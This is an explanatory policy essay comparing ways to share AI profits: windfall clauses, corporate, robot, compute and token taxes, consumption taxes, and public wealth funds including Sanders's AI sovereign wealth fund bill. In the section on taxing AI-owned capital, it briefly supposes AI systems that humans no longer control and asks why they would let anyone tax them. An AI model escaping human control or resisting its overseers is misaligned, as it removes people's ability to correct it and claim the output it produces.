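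The restructuring was only two months old at the time, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, which would make the shares easier to sell, but it hadn't settled on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI risks, though it didn't say at first when it would spend the money.

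OpenAI dropped its profit cap before the cap had redirected any profits, while investors were offering billions for its removal. A windfall clause would face the same pressure. But OpenAI's nonprofit had legal rights that public officials were willing to defend, which is probably why it received a stake worth $130 billion. An independent charity with a contract might do better still, because the company's directors couldn't settle the matter among themselves.

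### Pledges that nobody can enforce

Anthropic's safety policy is an example of a promise that no one outside the company had a contract to enforce. In 2023 the company committed to pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. The policy concerned safety, not money, so it is little guide to how a court would treat a windfall clause. But a signatory losing investors to its rivals could make the same argument for dropping the clause, and it could drop a purely voluntary clause just as easily.

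Some AI founders have promised their own money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the Giving Pledge, a nonbinding promise by billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth. Personal pledges don't depend on a company earning 1% of world output, so they could raise money even if the windfall clause pays nothing.

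The record of the Giving Pledge isn't encouraging. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), from the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, found that among the living Americans who signed in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given away half of their wealth. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had kept the pledge. Living signers may still keep it through their wills, but many have grown richer much faster than they have given money away. The windfall clause would avoid this kind of delay by setting an amount for each year.

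Founders can also make binding promises. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the Founders Pledge, which commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares, so the money comes due when they have the cash to pay. They also describe Google's promise, made before it listed its shares in 2004, to give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits in some form. Google followed through the next year. But a windfall clause might require a company to give up 20% of its profits above the threshold, decades after agreeing to it.

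## Taxing AI gains

A government can tax a company without its consent, so a profits tax applies even to companies that would never sign a windfall clause. It also raises money in ordinary years as well as after an enormous success. But the revenue goes to the government that collects it, while a windfall clause can direct money anywhere in the world.

A company whose profits equaled 1% of world output in 2026 would earn $1.28 trillion. Under the 2020 schedule, it would owe 0.009% of world output, or about $11.5 billion. If the United States taxed all of that profit at its 21% corporate rate, the company would owe about $269 billion, 23 times as much.

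| Profits as a share of world output | Clause payment | 21% profits tax |
|---|---|---|
| One company, 1% | $11.5 billion | $269 billion |
| Ten companies, 0.5% each | $51 billion | $1.34 trillion |
| One company, 5% | $1.04 trillion | $1.34 trillion |
| One company, 20% | $8.7 trillion | $5.4 trillion |

The tax raises as much from ten companies as from one with the same total profit. The clause raises more than the tax only when a single company earns over about 11% of world output. Deductions and foreign subsidiaries would lower the tax bill in practice, but in the first row, a company that avoided half the tax would still pay more than eleven times what it would owe under the clause.

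However, the 21% tax already exists, and Congress already has uses for the money, so it is fairer to compare the clause with a rise in the tax rate. Raising the rate from 21% to 22% would bring in $12.8 billion from the company in the first row, slightly more than the clause would. The $269 billion from the existing tax comes to about $790 for each American and nothing for anyone else, while the clause payment comes to $1.40 for each person in the world.

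### Why AI strains the present system

The US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on labour income. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, found that individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in 84% of federal revenue in 2024, including tax on investment income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labour. By their figures, payroll taxes make up 36% of revenue and individual income taxes 49%, and about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

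When a company replaces an employee with software, the government loses the tax on that person's pay and gains some tax on the company's extra profit. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. The loss would be especially large if AI replaced well-paid office workers, who pay a large share of income tax. If competition made AI cheap, there might be little extra profit to tax.

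Economic growth would offset some of this. Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, a 3.3% increase (summarised in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. By comparison, the forecast deficit for 2030 is $2.2 trillion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

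ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, thinks the danger to revenue is exaggerated. It calculates that revenue would fall only if the labour share dropped from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and that growth would restore the revenue a year later. This is probably right about total revenue. But in Anthropic's "extreme" scenario, workers' combined pay hardly changes while the economy grows by 32%. Taxes on pay would then raise about as much as before, while the country would be much richer and many more people would be out of work.

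Raising taxes on pay would become less effective as labour's share of output fell. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) derive the most that a labour tax can raise, given that people work less as the rate rises. If a 10% rise in take-home pay makes people work about 5% more, their formula gives a maximum of 46% of output when the labour share is 60%. When the labour share is 30%, the maximum is 26%, and reaching it takes a tax rate of 87%. All levels of US government together now collect about 25% of output.

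Analysts disagree about whether the system taxes capital more lightly than labour. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* points out that both face top federal rates of about 40%. For capital, this combines the 21% that a company pays on its profit with the 23.8% that a rich shareholder pays on what is left. But few owners pay the full amount. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the extra capital income from AI would face an average rate of about 15%, against 25.9% on the income of the top fifth of households generally. In their most disruptive scenario, where all the extra income goes to capital, federal debt after 30 years is lower by 49% of GDP than it would be without the AI boom. At the 25.9% rate, it would be lower by 94% of GDP.

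### Taxes on profits and shareholders

The corporate income tax applies to a company's sales minus its wages, interest and other costs. US companies can often deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that spends $100 million on chips then saves $21 million in tax, so the government has in effect paid for 21% of the chips, and it later collects 21% of what they earn. If the chips earn only the normal return, the least that would persuade someone to invest, the government earns only that return on its $21 million. It makes a net gain only if the chips earn more.

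So the tax falls mostly on rents, and it discourages investment less than its rate suggests. Dynan and colleagues cite official estimates that put the effective tax rate at about 6% for new equipment that earns just enough to cover its cost of funding. If a company borrows to buy the equipment and deducts the interest, the effective rate can be negative, which makes the tax a subsidy.

Shareholders pay most of a tax on rents. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that workers end up paying taxes on capital, because companies invest less, which slows productivity growth and holds down wages. This can happen when the tax discourages investment that would have made workers more valuable. The risk is smaller when machines replace workers, since fewer machines would then mean more demand for labour.

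Companies usually avoid the tax by moving profits. An AI developer can transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary large fees to use the model. The model still runs in the same data centre for the same customers, but the profit is recorded abroad. A global minimum tax on large companies is meant to make this less worthwhile.

Capital gains tax applies to the rise in an asset's value, usually only when the owner sells. If a founder's shares go from $1 million to $100 million, the founder owes no tax until selling them. Selling them all would incur about $23.6 million in tax at the top federal rate. The founder can instead keep the shares and borrow against them to fund spending. If the founder still holds them at death, the heirs can treat $100 million as their starting value, and nobody pays income tax on the $99 million gain.

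Shareholders bear the capital gains tax, which mainly distorts behavior by encouraging them to keep shares they would otherwise sell. Raising the rate alone strengthens that incentive. Ending the rule that resets the taxable gain to zero at death would do more to stop avoidance, because waiting would then only postpone the tax. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes special taxes on AI, argues in Fortune (2026) that investors in AI will owe ordinary capital gains tax when they sell, but those who hold their shares until death avoid tax on those gains.

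An excess profits tax applies only to profits above some normal level. In theory it is close to ideal, because the investment would have been worthwhile without the excess, and shareholders bear the cost. But a windfall is hard to tell from the reward for a risky bet. Suppose ten start-ups each spend $1 billion on an ambitious model. Nine fail, and the tenth takes in $12 billion. Its $11 billion profit looks like a windfall, but the investors as a group made only $2 billion. A 50% tax on the winner's profit would turn that gain into a $3.5 billion loss, so investors who expected the tax wouldn't have funded any of the ten.

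The government could fix this by refunding half of the losers' costs, which would leave the investors with half of their $2 billion gain. Korinek and Lockwood note that treating gains and losses equally is hard in practice, and a legislature might balk at sending cheques to failed AI companies. If the tax covered only AI, companies would also argue over which of their profits came from it. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, add that substantial revenue may be years away.

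### Taxes on machines and AI use

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, robots and robotaxis, among other things. Most of them raise the price of either the machines or the work the machines do.

A tax on automated labour, often called a robot tax, charges employers for using machines in place of people. Suppose a warehouse can pay a worker $32,000 a year or rent a robot for $30,000. A robot tax of $5,000 a year would lead it to keep the worker. The work would cost $2,000 more than with an untaxed robot, and the government would collect nothing from the tax. If the robot's price later fell to $10,000, only a tax above $22,000 would keep the worker in the job. At lower rates, the warehouse would use the robot, pay the tax and try to pass the cost on to its customers.

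Korinek and Lockwood generally advise against such a tax while people are still the main consumers, because it reduces economic output. They accept one good reason for it, from work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If helping displaced workers through ordinary taxes and benefits is costly, it can be worth losing some output to steer companies towards technology that makes workers more useful. The tax stops working once machines are so much cheaper than workers that no plausible tax would change which one companies choose.

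A robot tax is also hard to define. A spreadsheet does work that clerks once did, but a new company that uses one and never employed clerks hasn't replaced anyone. The government could instead make people cheaper to employ by abolishing payroll taxes, which Dynan and colleagues estimate would cut the cost of labour by roughly 15%. This would avoid the need to define a robot, but it would give up about a third of federal revenue and weaken the idea that workers have earned their Social Security pensions by paying in.

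A compute tax applies to AI hardware or to the processing it does. Data centre owners and AI developers pay first, then try to recover the cost from their customers. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Developers could avoid the tax by building data centres abroad. Gordon and Patel also observe that there is less compute to tax as training becomes more efficient.

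Processing is also hard to measure. Leahey (2026) points out that Senator Kelly's bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would price computation but defines the unit as 10 kilobytes of data. File size is a poor measure of the computing used, since a model can work much longer on a short mathematical proof than on a long email.

A token tax is a tax on the output of AI models, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress that would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. Users would probably bear much of the tax through higher prices. Large companies could avoid it by running freely available models on their own computers, unless the law taxed that use too.

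The effect of a tax on AI depends on whether businesses pay it. If a software firm, the hospital that buys its software and the insurer that pays the hospital all use taxed AI, each passes its tax on and the patient pays for all three. A company that did everything itself with a single model might owe less, so the tax would favour large companies for no good reason. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax only sales to final consumers. This prevents the tax from accumulating at each stage, but it exempts the business use most likely to replace workers.

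Gordon and Patel see a conflict in all taxes of this kind. A tax high enough to slow the use of AI leaves less AI to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow that use.

### Taxes on consumption

Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue as pay shrinks. Under a 25% sales tax, someone with $125 can buy $100 worth of goods, the same as if the $125 were taxed at 20%. A lasting 25% consumption tax therefore works like a 20% tax on all wages plus a one-time 20% levy on everything people already own. The levy falls heavily on the rich, and the consumption tax doesn't discourage saving because the rate is the same whenever people spend.

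A tax on investment returns discourages saving because people can avoid it by spending their money immediately. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 over 30 years, but to only $281 if the government takes 30% of each year's return.

Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poor households, which spend nearly all of what they earn, but an equal payment to everyone can reverse this. With a 25% tax and a payment of $5,000, a person who buys $20,000 worth of goods breaks even, and anyone who buys less comes out ahead. A harder problem is that an AI billionaire who reinvests almost everything pays very little tax for a long time while gaining wealth and influence.

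Most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT). Each business charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT it paid on purchases, so business customers have a reason to ask for proper invoices, which makes cheating harder. The United States is the only G7 country without a VAT. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. At rates that high, more people would pay in cash, buy abroad or do work themselves that they used to pay others to do.

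In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) finds this shift less radical than they do. The US income tax already lets people deduct many kinds of saving, so for most households it works much like a tax on spending.

### When taxing capital or machines makes sense

In Korinek and Lockwood's basic model, a government can always replace a tax on normal returns with a higher consumption tax, compensate everyone who would lose, and still leave some people better off. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that everyone can borrow freely and that nobody's earning power changes over time. Neither assumption holds for someone who loses a career to AI and can't get a loan. Some economists recommend taxing capital income even today.

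The result also changes if evasion or politics limits the consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood show that the government should then tax capital income too, in an economy where people no longer earn wages and differ only in what they own. The first percentage point of this tax hardly affects saving but moves money from large owners to everyone else. The best rate is higher still if officials can't separate normal returns from rents on assets such as land, radio spectrum or unique datasets.

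Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn, so that little of it ever becomes human consumption. People could then share in the output only by taxing AI hardware and robots. They compare this to harvesting a growing forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, people should take a share of the AI's capital each year equal to the rate at which they discount the future, about 4%. Under other plausible assumptions about people's willingness to wait, the share is about 11%. Weinzierl asks why AI systems that humans no longer control would let anyone tax them.

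He also gives a reason to tax capital that doesn't depend on such a future. Nearly every rich country taxes dividends, capital gains and company profits, although under standard theory, normal returns should not be taxed. He thinks these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may be worth far more than the investment they discourage. The idea is hard to test, but it seems most relevant when a few owners get most of the gains.

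### What AI companies and David Gamage propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper published in April, warns that AI could erode the taxes that pay for Social Security and Medicaid. The passage quoted in Fortune (2026) suggests higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor", but it gives no rates or thresholds. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper also suggests a public wealth fund. Other proposals would finance such a fund through a one-time transfer of shares from AI companies.

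Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in June that taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains could pay for long-term income support, but he gave no rates. He expects rapid growth to provide plenty to tax, and thinks policymakers should worry less than usual about slowing it.

Both companies have a stake in which tax a government chooses. A developer losing money owes nothing under a profits tax but would owe a token tax from its first sale. A capital gains tax falls on its shareholders, and only when they sell. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) acknowledges that token and compute taxes would directly reduce the company's revenue and profits but says they deserve serious study. Anthropic's 2026 framework is more cautious and leaves new taxes until last.

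Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when he and Lockwood advised governments not to tax computing power. They disclosed the position and said Anthropic had no input. Their advice would suit any AI company, but it rests on a 1971 result in economics.

David Gamage, a tax policy expert, makes more specific proposals. In Anthropic's summary, he would treat a multinational and all its subsidiaries as one business and tax its profit according to where its customers are. If a developer made $100 billion in profit worldwide and 40% of its sales were in the United States, the country would tax $40 billion of that profit, even if a subsidiary in a tax haven owned the model. He would also stop large businesses from avoiding company-level tax by organising themselves as partnerships.

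Gamage suggests adding a low-rate tax on the value of a business, because a company that hides its profits would still owe something. At a rate of 0.2%, a developer worth $500 billion would pay $1 billion a year even if it reported no profit, though it could dispute the valuation.

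## Public ownership of AI companies

A government could own part of an AI company instead of taxing it. If a public wealth fund held the shares, citizens would gain whenever the shares paid dividends or rose in value. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman all spoke in favour of public stakes in AI companies. Sanders wants half of each company, while people in the industry have talked about 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

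### How a public wealth fund works

A fund first needs assets. Norway and Alaska built theirs by saving oil revenue. A government without a surplus can borrow money to buy shares, accept them as gifts, ask for them in return for something a company needs, or collect them as a tax.

Norway set up its fund in 1990, and it now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. The government pays its petroleum income into the fund, the central bank invests it, and a budget guideline limits spending to about 3% of the fund's value a year. That comes to nearly $12,000 per citizen, which Norwegians receive mostly as public services. The fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies. It votes its shares, but it may hold at most 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, so it is never in a position to run one.

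Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) puts the fund's value at $91 billion. A state corporation manages the fund, and each year lawmakers can draw 5% of its five-year average value and divide the money between the state budget and a payment to residents. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and is $1,200 this year. A 5% draw on $91 billion would come to about $6,000 per resident, so most of the money goes to the budget.

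A fund that pays out more than it earns after inflation will shrink. If it earns 4% a year after inflation, it can pay out 4% a year forever, but if it pays out 6%, it will lose about a third of its value in 20 years.

### A share instead of a trigger

A public stake has no profit threshold. The fund owns its share from the start and receives the same fraction of every dividend. The table compares the windfall clause with public stakes in three futures where AI companies together earn 5% of world output. The figures leave out tax and are based on the companies paying out all their profits.

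| Future | Windfall clause | 5% public stake | 50% public stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company earns 5% of world output | $1.04 trillion | $320 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Ten companies earn 0.5% each | $51 billion | $320 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Fifty companies earn 0.1% each | Nothing | $320 billion | $3.2 trillion |

A 5% stake in a single company yields more than the clause until the company's profits reach about 1.3% of world output, or $1.6 trillion, so the stake does better in the scenarios where the clause is weakest. But it also yields little if competition passes the gains on to customers, or if the fund owns no shares in the winning company. An American fund's payments, like US tax revenue, would stay in the country.

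### Senator Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate in June. The bill would tax AI companies in shares instead of money. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, halving its existing owners' stake. The government would get half of every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that some founders use to control their companies.

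The tax would apply to any business with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Because the test uses sales before costs, a company could lose half its shares while still unprofitable. The tax also doesn't rise gradually with sales, so if a start-up worth $4 billion increased its sales from $199 million to $201 million, its owners would lose $2 billion. The windfall clause uses brackets to avoid this kind of jump.

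The bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI operations from their other businesses. Google would have to split its Gemini models from its search engine. The bill would also bar companies in other industries from owning an AI company, so Microsoft would apparently have to give up its stake in OpenAI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes the result as an entirely new regulatory regime for the technology industry.

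A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the fund's votes allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but would not be required to seek high returns. The fund's directors could put these goals ahead of the company's finances, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

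Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on direct payments, health care, housing and similar purposes, but it would have to vote for the spending.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

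The idea is much more popular than those prospects suggest. In a June survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). That is high for such a drastic measure, but support could fall after opponents spend months telling voters about the costs.

### Smaller and voluntary stakes

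In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper but did not specify its size. The fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay its returns directly to people, whether or not they already owned investments, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that the talks were very preliminary, that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes, and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. A week later Altman said such reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron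 (2026) cites a more recent news report that Altman had privately denied any such plan. It is unclear whether the offer still stands.

Trump has been enthusiastic but vague. He ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Schena finds that his administration has made little progress on it. Instead, federal agencies have made 30 deals worth $27 billion with companies such as Intel and US Steel, and no law directs the income to a specific purpose. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* that Trump said in June that stakes in AI companies would make the public "very rich". By October his position was "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to a TIME interview that Cameron quotes.

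The investor Brad Gerstner promotes voluntary gifts to Trump Accounts, the new $1,000 investment accounts for most American children. He predicts more than $100 billion in further private commitments within a year, according to Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*. That would be about $1,400 per child if divided equally. Individuals own these accounts, so no public body would control the shares.

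In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could, but wouldn't have to, add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value grew tenfold, that could add 10 percentage points if each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, or 36 if it is always measured from the baseline. Because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, the public owns nothing until the fund gives something away. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom Pollard and Grantham-Philips interviewed, called it "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now.

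In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes expanding the government's Sovereign AI Fund into a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company succeed. This is still one politician's proposal, and it has no fixed percentage.

### What each American would receive

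In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimated the fund's size from June share prices. A 50% stake worth $7 trillion implies a combined value of $14 trillion for the companies. The table divides the value of several possible stakes equally among about 341 million Americans.

| Stake | Total value | Value per American, once | Payment per American each year, at 4% |
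|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of a company worth $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of a company worth $2 trillion | $100 billion | $293 | $12 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

The two columns on the right are alternatives. A fund would have to sell its whole stake to give everyone $125, so it could not make a second payment. At the 5% rate in Sanders's bill, the $7 trillion fund would pay about $1,030 a year.

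Anthropic's valuation has risen since June. Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, and by November reports put it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026). At the November valuation, a 5% payout on half of Anthropic alone would be roughly $110 to $150 per American.

Even the largest of these payments is small compared with a salary. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, by Prospect's figures, so $350 billion a year would replace about 3% of their pay. Alaska's fund is six times as large per resident as Sanders's would be per American, yet this year's payment is only $1,200.

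### Where the cash would come from

Sanders's bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable.

Cameron points out that technology companies pay small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and that a 5% dividend is about ten times the usual rate. At 0.5%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per American instead of $1,000. For the fund to receive the full $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the same dividends as the fund. That is more than twice Nvidia's expected profit this year, and few of the other companies earn nearly as much.

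Cameron concludes that the government must choose between controlling the companies and spending the proceeds, since it can raise cash only by selling its shares. Selling 5% of the remaining shares each year would cut the fund's stake from 50% to 30% in ten years. But mature companies can pay large dividends, which would provide cash without a sale, and a fund with half the votes could press for them once the companies had less need to invest. The harder problem is that people who lose their jobs in the next few years would need the money before then.

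The fund might also be worth less than $7 trillion, because investors would pay less for a company whose directors could legally put other goals ahead of profit. If share prices fell by 30%, the 5% payment would drop to about $720.

### When the regulator owns the shares

A government that owns shares in AI companies loses money if its rules lower their value. Suppose a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by a tenth, from $14 trillion to $12.6 trillion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $70 billion, while one with a 50% stake would lose $700 billion. With the larger stake, everyone expecting a payment from it would have a reason to oppose the rule.

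The talks with OpenAI show how owning shares in an AI company could cast doubt on a government's decisions about regulating it. When the 5% offer was reported, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A week later, OpenAI said it had permission. Nothing suggests that one affected the other, but a government that owned shares would struggle to convince OpenAI's rivals of that. Prospect suggests that 5% might be a good deal for Altman if it secured protection from regulation or a ban on competing Chinese models.

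Defenders of public stakes can fairly reply that the government already gains when AI companies grow, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. But the tax applies to every company, including newcomers, while a government that owns shares gains by favouring the companies in which it holds them. Holding stakes across the whole industry would reduce this problem but would not protect start-ups or free models.

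Prospect cites Norway as a warning because the country still issues Arctic oil and gas licences while promoting environmental sustainability. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Norway's dependence on oil comes from oil revenue, which it would collect with or without a fund. The fund's shares in thousands of foreign companies make the country less dependent on oil over time. A fund made up of American AI shares would instead tie the government more closely to an industry it regulates.

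Sanders sees public ownership as a way to strengthen regulation. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Cameron asks why the government wouldn't simply pass a law. Directors have some advantages over lawmakers, because they see a company's plans early and can object to a particular decision without waiting for Congress. But the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in ways that coordinate competing companies. If the commission delayed a risky model at one company, a rival could release a similar one, and delaying both might break the law.

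A fund could own non-voting shares, as in the version of the windfall clause that pays a nonprofit in shares. That would keep politicians out of company decisions, but the government would still lose money when it regulated the companies.

### Putting everything in one industry

Norway's fund can lose its whole investment in any one company with little effect on its total value. Sanders's fund would own only AI companies, whose fortunes are closely linked. According to Prospect, Nvidia invested $100 billion in OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI committed to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. If demand for AI disappointed investors, the developer, the chipmaker and the data centre owner could all lose value at the same time.

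Sanders's office answers that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if the fund lost half its value, a household that had come to rely on $1,030 per person would get about $515 per person. The bill averages the fund's value over only one year, so payments would fall soon after the market did. With a five-year average like Alaska's, payments would fall by about a tenth in the first year.

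The Intel stake is a more encouraging example. The government took 9.9% of the company in August 2025, and by July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400%, though Axios notes that chip stocks had risen broadly. One successful investment in a good year for the industry is weak evidence about how risky such stakes are.

There is also a case for concentrating a fund in AI shares as insurance against job losses from AI. A translator who may lose work to AI would be better protected by shares that rise when AI succeeds than by a diversified portfolio. Like the windfall clause, however, such a fund would pay little if AI destroyed jobs while competition kept AI profits low. OpenAI's version, with stakes in companies beyond the AI industry, would cover more of these cases but would gain less if a few AI companies took most of the profit.

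### Whether Congress can take the shares

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Ordinary taxes don't count as takings, which is presumably why Sanders's bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity.

A court might decide that the charge isn't a tax, even if the law calls it one. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it made them set aside, which was 47% in one year. That programme was meant to support raisin prices, not to raise revenue, so the case doesn't settle the question. Opponents could also argue that a charge on owning a company is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That requirement would probably make the tax unworkable.

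If the government had to pay for the shares, most of the benefit would disappear. Borrowing $7 trillion at 4% interest would cost $280 billion a year, as much as the fund would distribute at a 4% payout. The public would gain only if the shares returned more than 4% a year.

Gifts avoid this legal problem, and so do trades like Byrne's. But a gift from a company waiting for its regulator's approval may not be entirely voluntary.

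### What happens to investment

A one-time tax on existing shares can't discourage investment that has already happened, though investors might fear another tax later. Sanders's office describes the tax as one-time, but the bill would also apply it whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for employees.

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, so the fund and the private owners each hold $50 billion. The company then raises $10 billion from new investors to build a data centre. It must also give the fund, for free, as many new shares as it sells. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The fund holds $55 billion of that, the new investors hold $10 billion, and the original private owners hold $45 billion.

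Those owners have lost $5 billion on an investment that broke even. The data centre would have to be worth $20 billion for them to recover their $50 billion. With a 5% public stake on the same terms, it would have to be worth only about $10.5 billion.

Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting their profits instead of issuing shares. That would be much easier for Nvidia than for a developer that loses money and pays its researchers partly in stock. Congress could exempt shares sold to raise money, but the fund's percentage would then shrink each time a company sold them.

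Critics in The Center Square also expect AI companies to move abroad. To guard against this, the bill would treat a foreign parent as American if the old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if managers run it mainly from the United States and it keeps substantial business there. That would stop a company from avoiding the bill simply by reincorporating abroad, but it would do much less to stop founders from starting their next company in London or Singapore.

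### How far AI resembles oil

Norway and Alaska charge companies for oil that belongs to the public. The oil can't move, and companies know the terms before they drill. The state receives cash, which it can invest in many other assets before the oil runs out. The US government, by contrast, doesn't own the AI companies, has no surplus to invest, and would receive shares in businesses that still need large amounts of money.

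Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because developers built it from books, art, code and conversations that millions of people produced. Even if that gives the public a fair claim, it doesn't make AI companies less mobile or their profits more certain.

Electricity and land are more like oil. Byrne writes that another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to Britain's grid, and that Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A government that could provide power several years sooner would have something valuable to exchange for shares, and companies could refuse the deal. But the government would have to choose its shares carefully, because a stake in a British data centre would be worth little if the AI developer using it recorded most of the profit in another country.

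## Spreading skills, access and capital before the profits arrive

Public stakes in AI companies are one form of predistribution. Education, access to AI tools, stronger unions and a different choice of technology could also make market incomes more equal. The political scientist Jacob Hacker introduced the term in a 2011 talk in Oslo. In On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*, an August 2026 radio interview, he said that he and his co-author Paul Pierson disagreed with economists who thought markets alone had made the United States more unequal. Hacker and Pierson blamed the decline of unions, the deregulation of finance and changes in how companies were run, all of which government had shaped.

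In his 1964 book *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, the economist James Meade worried that automation would push down wages while a few people owned the machines. One of his answers was to spread ownership through a "property-owning democracy", an idea the philosopher John Rawls later took up. As Huang and Manning summarise Rawls, a welfare state guarantees a minimum income but can leave most wealth and political influence in a few hands. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and skills widely, so that citizens can manage their own affairs and have similar influence over politics. Huang and Manning say Rawls ranked it above every other system, but he thought a liberal form of socialism could also be just.

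Rawls's methods included progressive taxation and limits on inheritance, so the line between redistribution and predistribution is blurry. A tax on large fortunes that funds schools takes money the market has already allocated, but it also changes what the pupils will earn.

### Skills, tools and shares

Huang and Manning want to start by teaching people to use AI and making AI systems work in more languages. This should raise market incomes because employers will pay more for workers who can do more.

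They also want to give more people access to AI, so that those people can produce things themselves instead of waiting to be hired. A free AI model is no use to a shopkeeper without reliable electricity, so international funds would pay for power, internet connections and payment systems. Developers would charge less in poorer regions, and governments might give every citizen a basic allocation of computing power.

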